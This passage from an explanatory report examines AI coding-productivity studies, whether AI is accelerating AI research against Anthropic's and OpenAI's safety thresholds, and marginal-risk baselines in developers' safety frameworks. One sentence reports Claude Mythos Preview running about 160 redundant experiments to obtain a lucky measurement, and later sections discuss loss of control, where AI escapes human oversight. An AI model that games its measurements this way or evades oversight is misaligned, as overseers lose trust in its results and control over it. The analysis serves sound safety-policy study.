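He and colleagues prefer the figure of 1.46. They argue that AI caused much of a steep rise in output in early 2026, so the estimates in the last row, which treat that rise as a general trend, are too low. This is plausible because the usage logs covered only two AI tools, so some supposed non-adopters may have been using others. Someone studying old company records can't prevent such contamination with firewalls, as biology researchers can. But output may also have risen among non-adopters because their boss had told everyone to produce more, and we can't tell from the records which explanation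 is right.

Nobody randomised the order of adoption, so developers may have started using AI in the same month as they took on a busy new project. He et al. found no sign that output was rising before adoption, which makes this less of a worry but can't rule out a change in the same month.

They also checked whether developers had simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later undid stayed roughly flat, so there is no sign of a sudden collapse in quality. Even so, the change in review means that a merged pull request in 2026 is not quite the same unit of output as one in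 early 2025.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked output beyond the pull request. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Fewer people used AI then, which reduces contamination of the comparison group by AI use. However, other changes on GitHub during the year could look like effects of AI. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI.

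Three generations of AI tools together increased commits, the batches of changes that developers save, by an estimated 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions for users, rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase.

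Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which AI-written code and human effort are poor substitutes. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, finished output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the amount of code and $H$ is the human effort of checking and releasing it. The exponents correspond to the researchers' estimate of how substitutable the two are. If both start at 1 and AI triples the code, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more checking or AI took over some of it, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied.

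The 180% figure, which a developer would naturally quote to advertise a coding tool, may well be right for commits, but it is a poor measure of how much more software people get to use. Releases are a better measure, though they miss improvements in quality, and users may take longer than three months to find a new app.

### Getting the comparison back

A company introducing a new AI agent could randomly choose which teams get it first. In such a staggered roll-out, the waiting teams serve as controls, and nobody has to give up the AI tools they already use. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the study by He and colleagues, in which developers chose when to start.

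But a staggered roll-out measures what the new agent adds to existing AI tools, rather than what AI adds in total. The control group also disappears once the last team gets the agent, which may be before the agent's full effect shows. In the study by He and colleagues, developers' output was 1.5 times its earlier level three months after adoption and twice that level after nine. If teams share reviewers, the extra code from the first teams could also slow down the teams still waiting and make the agent look better than it is.

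METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. Higher pay would probably bring back some of the missing developers, but METR cut pay while AI tools were improving, so it is hard to tell how much the pay cut reduced participation. In METR's survey, the median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, or about $3,600 for someone who earns $150,000 a year. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and the answers varied enormously.

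Paying developers to work without AI also can't restore their old habits. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers are out of practice, a trial measures how much productivity they lose without AI, which may be more than they gained by adopting it.

Other designs have their own problems. If METR assigned each developer to use AI for either all tasks or none, developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of the keenest AI users would probably refuse to join. If it gave every developer the same fixed tasks, they couldn't hold any back, but the tasks might not resemble their normal work.

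A cheaper approach uses no control group. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time the person actually spent, counting each ten-minute period only once even if several agents were running. This handles parallel work much better than the trial did.

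The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. In a comparison of 34 estimates, the AI judge's times were usually longer than people's. The transcripts also leave out work that people do without AI, so someone who is four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall. Some of the work would not have been done at all without AI, and in a sample of eight pull requests by one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. Epoch AI, a research group that used AI judges to estimate the effort behind OpenAI's Codex software, also describes its results as an upper bound.

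METR suggests testing the transcript method against a randomised trial, which would show how far the AI judge's estimates are from real work without AI. That trial would again need developers willing to do some of their most AI-friendly tasks without AI.

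## Whether AI is speeding up AI research, and against which earlier pace

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. If each model helps its developer produce a better one sooner, progress could keep accelerating and perhaps outpace safety work. Some developers therefore require stricter safeguards once AI speeds up AI research past a set threshold.

A threshold such as "twice the pace of progress" requires an earlier pace that counts as normal. It also requires an estimate of how much of any increase AI caused, because a company that doubles its staff or computing power may also progress faster. A company could randomise AI access among its engineers, as METR did with outside programmers, but it can't observe how fast the company as a whole would have progressed without AI.

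### What the policies compare with

Anthropic has reworded its threshold several times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarised the threshold as the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with algorithms that make better use of it. Version 3.0, from February 2026, named a reference period by requiring AI to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April it clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

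The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and names no period. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect. It must also be twice as fast as the fastest progress that Anthropic has observed, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. Finally, it must be plausible that automated research or engineering caused much of the increase, rather than extra staff, computing power or general productivity. (A model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.)

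Doubling the rate of AI progress means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the effective scale-up is ninefold. At twice that rate, a year would bring an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses 2024 as the baseline for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to their 2024 baseline. One way to reach the higher "Critical" level is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

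| Policy | Reference | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Progress in 2018–2024 | Two years of progress in one |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Expected rate, and fastest extended rate without significant AI help | Double both, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, High | Its researchers in 2024 | The equivalent of a good engineer assisting each researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | Progress in 2024 | A model generation in a fifth of the time |

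OpenAI's High level is based on how much a model helps researchers, so a model could reach it without changing the pace of progress, for instance if a shortage of chips held research back. Anthropic's threshold is based on the pace itself, so it depends much more on which earlier pace the company uses for comparison.

### One index, several ratios

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, shows how much the choice of earlier pace matters. The best score from any company rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

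| Reference period | Points a year | Latest pace as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | about 8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 to o1 (March 2023 to December 2024) | about 9 | 1.7 |
| After April 2024 (data to December 2025) | about 15 | 1.1 |

Progress on this index is now about twice as fast as it was before April 2024, and about as fast as it has been since then. If Anthropic used this index as its measure, and the rate before April 2024 resembled the 2018–2024 average, the latest pace would just about meet the version 3.0 threshold. If Anthropic instead expected progress to continue at 15 points a year, version 3.4 would require 30 points a year.

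The index covers the whole frontier, so a higher rate doesn't mean that any particular company has sped up. It also doesn't show why the rate rose. But according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged before February 2025. If other companies were similar, AI-written code can't explain much of a speed-up that began in April 2024.

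This is a good argument for including a test of attribution. Someone who took the pace before April 2024 as normal, and credited AI with everything above it, would have mistaken an improvement that came mostly from people and computing power for the start of a feedback loop. It also supports Anthropic's higher reference, because it suggests that progress can nearly double without much help from AI.

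### Claude Mythos Preview's jump above trend

At the start of 2026, Anthropic mainly tested whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. In February, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that none of 16 surveyed employees thought the model could, although it had roughly reached the benchmark scores Anthropic had set as warning signs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, estimated with low confidence that progress had been "relatively steady over the last year or so".

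In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published that April, Anthropic introduced a test of the trend. It built its own version of Epoch's index, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It kept only the Claude models that had set a new company record, fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, and divided the second slope by the first. Anthropic did this for three dates, corresponding to the three models before Mythos Preview. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one.

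The lowest of these ratios is close to 2, and the highest is far above that. But the highest is poor evidence of a lasting change, because its second line starts at Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview. Over such a short period, a small delay can halve the ratio. For example, if a company normally gains 15 points a year and its newest model scores 8 points more than one released two months earlier, its rate is 48 points a year, or 3.2 times the usual pace. If the same model had taken two more months to finish, the rate would have been 24 points a year, or 1.6 times the usual pace.

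The score for Mythos Preview is uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well. Anthropic also found that the size of the bend varied a lot depending on which benchmarks and method it used.

The distance from the trend is easier to interpret than the slope. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. Opus 4.7 was one point above the line, within the margin of error. *How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis, puts Mythos Preview a month or two ahead of the pace of recent AI progress on many benchmarks. It compares the model with the field rather than with Anthropic's earlier models, so the two figures could both be right if those earlier models were slightly behind the field.

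### Anthropic's case that AI did not cause it

Anthropic concluded that the jump did not reflect a doubling caused by AI. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people responsible for the gains, who confirmed that they had made the key advances without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail but published little, because the advances are commercially and scientifically sensitive.

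Researchers' accounts of where their ideas came from are relevant evidence, since a researcher usually knows whether an idea came from a colleague or a chatbot. These accounts are weaker evidence about speed. An engineer who had the crucial idea herself may still have tested it a month sooner because an AI model wrote the code for her experiments. To rule that out, she would have to judge how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR's 2025 trial showed that experienced programmers can be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

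Anthropic also argues that the trend looks backward, since any help AI gave in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and the trend can't show what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors. This is correct as a point about measurement, but it isn't reassuring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, we should expect a stronger model to cause a larger one. The argument therefore gives no reason to think the risk is low unless earlier models contributed little, as the interviews indicated.

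In the first weeks of internal use, some employees credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only positive claims, so it could have missed cases in which the model helped more than anyone realised.

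Its remaining argument is that a large gain in individual productivity produces a much smaller gain in overall progress. The argument depends on a conversion from one to the other that Anthropic has not published and outside researchers have tried to reconstruct.

Anthropic gives more weight to daily experience with the model than to any of these arguments. In that experience, the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. For example, after one optimisation task Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. Such failures are good evidence that the model couldn't work as a senior researcher, but weaker evidence about acceleration, because a tool can speed up researchers a great deal without replacing any of them. Anthropic thinks a tool that doesn't replace researchers is unlikely to produce a dramatic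 acceleration unless it is extraordinarily good at some core part of the work. Even so, Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Later system cards reached the same conclusion but added little evidence about the trend. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model's research abilities were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, but found no dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. The trend test uses only models that set a new record, so neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 could show whether the jump at Mythos Preview began a faster trend.

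### From lines of code to overall progress

People often conflate four quantities: how much code employees write, how productive each employee is, how much research labour the company effectively has, and how fast its models improve. Each tends to increase by a smaller multiple than the one before it.

The amount of code has grown most. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The opening of Anthropic's essay gives the comparison period as 2021–2025 instead. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and climbed during 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and lower the multiple. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code in May 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Human code review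 has also become a bottleneck at the company.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about their individual productivity. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work, such as elaborate dashboards, that nobody would have done by hand. But according to the system card for Opus 4.7, the poll was informal and opt-in, conducted on Slack, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

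A survey of 16 employees for the February Risk Report found a median productivity gain of 100% with Opus 4.6. That survey and the later one covered different people, whom Anthropic recruited differently, so comparing them doesn't show that productivity doubled again in a month.

Research labour is harder to define. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, uses a measure it calls serial labour acceleration, which is how much faster every employee would have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for the company losing its AI tools. This is a more demanding measure than the time AI saved on last week's tasks, since nobody would have chosen some of those tasks without AI. A fourfold acceleration is also worth more than four times as many staff, because extra people have to coordinate and can't always work in parallel.

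Redwood's best guess, held with low confidence, was that the speedup at Anthropic was about 1.55-fold. If the true speedup were fourfold, its author would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years rather than four years.

### Redwood's conversion

To get from labour to progress, Redwood assumes that research on algorithms needs both people and computing power for experiments. It also assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and a third from larger training runs, which faster employees don't speed up. If $L$ is the labour acceleration and computing power stays the same, the pace of progress is multiplied by

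$$P = \tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

When $L$ is 4, algorithmic research goes about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times. Redwood considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well, and they give very different results:

| Exponent on labour | Pace if labour is 4 times as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.75× | 5.3× |
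| 0.7 | 2.1× | 3.7× |

A fourfold acceleration could therefore be well below Anthropic's threshold or slightly above it, depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold, about ten times the gain it observed. In Redwood's formula, that corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25, just below the lowest value in the table, and a fourfold gain would then speed up progress by only about 27%. Redwood is very sceptical of the 40-fold figure if Anthropic means labour acceleration in Redwood's sense, and says that another public model, from the AI Futures Project, would require about an eightfold acceleration to double the pace.

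Two things could explain part of the gap. Anthropic's survey may have measured something much looser than labour acceleration, so an answer of 40 might correspond to a far smaller true speed-up. Anthropic also allows for diminishing returns to research, meaning that each further improvement tends to take more effort than the last, while Redwood deliberately estimates only the immediate effect. Outsiders can't tell whether these explanations are enough without the wording of Anthropic's calculation. Redwood asks Anthropic to publish the model or have a third party review it privately.

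### Kwa's estimate from code

In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate research labour from the eightfold rise in code instead of from employees' reports. He presents the result as his own opinion and notes that some colleagues disagree.

His simplest model assumes that research requires both coding and other work, such as choosing experiments, and that AI speeds up only the coding. If researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time on code and now produce $M$ times as much of it, their total output is multiplied by

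$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With half their time on code and an eightfold rise, the result is the square root of eight, or 2.83.

Kwa then varied how easily extra code can substitute for other work, and the result stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions because two effects nearly cancel out. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers would move their time to other work. For code to rise eightfold anyway, AI must have made coding much faster (about 23-fold in one case), which would free up a lot of time. If extra code is a good substitute, researchers would spend most of their time coding, and a fivefold speed-up would explain the same rise.

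The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers spent on code, which Kwa set at half after asking people what seemed reasonable. A share of a third gives a result of exactly 2, and a quarter gives 1.7. He acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this share but does not vary it.

Each line of code may also be worth less than before. If AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the estimate for research labour to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, and output per person still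 rose from 2.5 times the old level then to eight times in the second quarter of 2026.

Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. If AI made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the simple model would give 3.2 instead of 2.83. There is some evidence that AI can help with this work. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and an AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's in 64% of cases. But Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better. In another 127 cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The model can be useful when a researcher is stuck, but these results don't show that its judgement is better than the researcher's overall.

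Kwa's central estimate for research labour is about 2.5-fold. He also converts his 2.83 into a 1.77-fold speed-up of AI research, which is close to Redwood's 1.75 only by coincidence. Redwood started from a fourfold labour acceleration and included the third of progress that comes from larger training runs, which Kwa's figure leaves out. With Redwood's full formula, 2.83 would give only about 1.5.

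| Quantity | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines of code per engineer | 8 | Anthropic's engineers in 2024 |
| Output reported by staff | about 4 | The same projects without AI |
| Research labour | 1.55 (Redwood Research) or 2.5 (Kwa) | Anthropic's staff without AI |
| Overall progress | 1.2 or 1.4 | The same computing power without AI |

The last row applies Redwood's formula to the two labour estimates. The results suggest that Anthropic was probably right that AI had not doubled its pace of progress by the spring of 2026, even if its 40-fold figure is far too high. A speedup of 20% to 40% is still substantial, given that AI wrote almost none of the company's code two years earlier.

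### When the reference rate already includes AI help

The "boiling frog" problem returns if the reference rate keeps rising. Suppose progress without AI would stay at 10 points a year, but AI raises the pace by 25% each year, to 12.5 points in the first year, then 15.6, 19.5 and 24.4. By the fourth year, the pace is more than double what it would have been without AI, but a company that updated its expectations each year to match the previous year's pace would never report a doubling, because each year is only 1.25 times as fast as the last.

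The wording of version 3.4 leaves some doubt about whether Anthropic has avoided this. Progress must be double both "the rate we'd expect" and the fastest extended rate observed in the absence of significant AI contributions. If "in the absence of" applies to both rates, the expected rate is what Anthropic would achieve without AI, and it doesn't rise as AI helps more. If the phrase applies only to the second rate, the expected rate could include several years of growing AI help, and progress would have to be double that rate if it were the higher of the two. Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity by adding one sentence.

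Even the AI-free rate depends on a judgement about when AI help became significant. Early 2025 is a reasonable date for Anthropic, since output per engineer began to climb that year. On Epoch's index, the faster pace began in April 2024, which leaves less than a year of rapid progress with little AI-written code. If that period covers three generations of models, the reference rate is about 15 points a year, and double that is about 30. If it doesn't, the reference rate could fall to about 8, and the latest pace of 16 would already be double. Whether AI had doubled the pace would then depend almost entirely on the second condition, that AI plausibly caused the increase.

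Fixing the reference pace at the 2018–2024 rate would stop it from drifting upwards, but as that rate ages, it becomes a worse estimate of how fast research would go without AI. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year, which on his assumptions adds about 60% a year to the resources going into research. A company could therefore double its old pace largely by buying chips. Anthropic excludes such growth from its threshold because it wants to detect a feedback loop. Kwa replies that this could let progress become very fast before the threshold applies. If research labour became 3.5 times as productive while computing power grew eightfold, he estimates that AI research would go about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a factor of two.

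AI can also be speeding up research while the overall pace stays steady. Anthropic uses overall progress to rule out AI acceleration, reasoning that if progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. That holds only if progress without AI would have continued at the old rate. If ideas were getting harder to find, and the pace without AI would have fallen from 15 points a year to 10, a 50% speedup from AI would keep it at 15, with a third of the progress depending on AI.

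Measuring labour directly would avoid that error, since it doesn't depend on the trend. Redwood suggests surveying employees who understand the different definitions of uplift and publishing the exact question, with the survey preferably run by a third party. Kwa would like Anthropic to check how wordy its AI-written code is and how much of their time researchers now spend coding. Neither proposal would settle how labour translates into progress, but better data on labour would at least narrow the current range of 1.55-fold to fourfold.

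## Marginal risk in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards and when it is too dangerous to release. Many of these decisions depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, rather than total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but warns that it is often unclear which AI systems the baseline should include.

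*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two baselines a developer can use to measure marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023, so the developer measures all the risk AI has added. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so the developer measures only the risk added by one release.

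Suppose an attacker had a 10% chance of success in 2023 (the pre-AI baseline), has a 22% chance with the best model now on the market (the post-AI baseline), and would have a 25% chance with a new model. The new model's marginal risk is 15 percentage points against the pre-AI baseline and 3 points against the post-AI baseline. A developer with a limit of 5 points could therefore release the model only if it used the post-AI baseline. Alaga and Chen found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

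A risk that did not exist before AI is entirely marginal when measured against a pre-AI baseline. Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight, is one example. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models and then the amount they add, but notes that this doesn't work in the same way for loss of control.

### What six companies compare with

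*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers the safety frameworks of thirteen organisations. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, and OpenAI has begun to rewrite its own.

| Company | Version | Main comparison |
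|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | AI models of 2023 for one weapons threshold; rivals' models when it defends a decision on marginal risk |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival's model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A world without this particular model |
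| Microsoft | February 2025 | Currently available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search |

(Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download.)

Anthropic uses both baselines. Under its current policy, a model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic defines "otherwise" as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. A new model can therefore cross this threshold even if a rival's 2026 model already gives the same help.

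Anthropic's May 2025 policy promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had also committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. But an exception allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

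In February 2026 Anthropic went much further by separating what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It doesn't commit to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic says its previous policy aimed at acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" whether other developers did the same, but this description overlooks the exception in that policy.

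In exchange, the new policy requires more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report that analyses the absolute risk remaining from each threat after safeguards. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' models pose similar risks, it must also explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, and how that affected its assessment;
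- what benefits there are in continuing;
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

When the marginal risk argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it also promises to delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it is significantly ahead.

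Under its safety framework, OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed. It would also have to judge that relaxing its safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025).

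OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rivals helps prevent a race to the bottom. If every developer made the same promise, none could use a rival's safeguards as a reason to adopt weaker ones, so a race would require at least one developer that hadn't made it. But OpenAI could still weaken its own safeguards almost as far as that developer did.

OpenAI was still using this framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with Critical cybersecurity capability. But the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company had announced a rewrite in August, so the clause may change.

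Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that lets it adjust its security against theft if publicly available models with similar capabilities have weaker security.

Meta's wording is the most permissive if taken literally. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies have equally capable models, neither is necessary, so neither would count as critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

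Amazon's wording could support either baseline. The company looks for material uplift over existing tools and gives internet search as an example. One evaluator could give the control group only a search engine, while another could also give it a rival's chatbot. Both could claim to be following the framework, although they might get very different results.

### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows some comparisons with other models. Williams and colleagues read its sixth commitment, on security, as permitting comparison with open models. This makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may also compare itself with competitors when deciding how to prevent misuse and accidents.

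The code separately lets a company do less testing, such as skipping an independent evaluation, if its model is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer. The reference model must either have completed the code's risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the code appeared. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

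Under these conditions, a company can't use a model it believes to be dangerous as a reference, whereas OpenAI's clause could allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards because of a rival's dangerous model. The conditions are weakest for older models, which can serve as references without having gone through the assessment.

### When withholding a model prevents little

An open-weight model with no safeguards might already give an attacker a 25% chance of success. If a company withholds a new model that would give the same chance, the attacker will use the free one, and legitimate users will lose a useful product. The new model adds 15 percentage points of risk relative to the pre-AI baseline, but withholding it would prevent none of that risk.

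The post-AI baseline is therefore the natural choice for deciding whether to release or withhold a model. It describes what would happen without the release, just as a regulator's baseline describes the world without a proposed rule. Williams and colleagues mention a precedent in biosecurity, where researchers sometimes consider the added risk of working with a virus relatively low if several laboratories already work with it, though they face much stricter oversight than AI companies do.

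Safeguards also cost money, so a company has reason to ask what they achieve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If attackers can switch to other models, that computing power might reduce more risk elsewhere.

Anthropic goes further, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true, but it is a forecast by a company that benefits from continuing development. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen.

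The argument is also weaker when the equivalent model doesn't exist yet. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Withholding a model might delay the danger by six months rather than prevent it. That delay could be very valuable if, for example, software companies used it to fix the flaws the model can find.

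A developer that includes rivals' expected models in its baseline gives no value to the delay before those models arrive. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. Anthropic's old exception came close to using such a baseline, since it applied even if a rival was only about to pass a threshold.

Anthropic's recent conduct suggests that it values delay. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that delay substantial given how close the leading companies are to one another.

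### Checking a rival's model

To use a competitor clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that each is difficult to establish and that the frameworks don't explain how companies would do it.

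Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having established whether the model needed them. A company knows much less about a rival's model, and the rival may publicly exaggerate the model's abilities or report results from tests that aren't comparable. Joint evaluations can help, and companies have occasionally run them.

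Safeguards are even harder to compare because companies keep some of them secret, and outsiders can't detect all of them by using the model. Different safeguards may also work equally well. A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards will relax its own safeguards too readily. Competitive pressure makes both errors more likely. If a company had an independent 80% chance of getting each of the three judgements right, it would get all three right only about half the time.

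Total misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from combining it with another. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions generally hold. An attacker may use the famous model without realising that a lesser-known one would help more. Running an open-weight model also takes hardware and some skill, which may deter the novices that safeguards are meant to stop.

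Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and only 40 would find and use the unsafe rival. If a popular chatbot then drops the same safeguards, the other 60 can get help too. The best model available to a well-informed attacker is no more dangerous than before, but the number of attackers with effective help has more than doubled.

### Harms that grow with the number of users

The post-AI argument applies to people who look for a dangerous model, but not to people harmed while using a chatbot for something else. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice, help with suicide, and damage to users' mental health. If a second company relaxes its safeguards, it exposes its own users to these risks, even if the first company's users already face them.

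If an unsafe chatbot seriously harms one in a million users a year, a reckless company with 10 million users harms ten people a year. If good safeguards prevent 90% of these cases, a careful company with 100 million users also harms ten. If the careful company then adopts its rival's standards, it harms 100, and the total rises from 20 to 110. Its chatbot is no more dangerous than its rival's, but releasing it without the safeguards causes 90 more cases of serious harm a year.

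Small loss-of-control risks can add up across AI systems. Williams and colleagues point out that if one system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, adding another like it could double that probability. They also worry that escaped systems could interact and make each other more dangerous.

The marginal risk behaves strangely when the risks are large. Suppose five developers each run a system with an independent 50% chance of causing the same disaster. The chance that at least one does so is

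$$1 - 0.5^5 = 96.9\%$$

If one developer withdrew while the other four continued, the chance would fall to 93.8%. Each developer could truthfully say that its system adds only about 3 points, so all five would stay within a 5-point limit. But if all five withdrew, the chance would be zero. The post-AI baseline is most lenient here because the other developers are so reckless.

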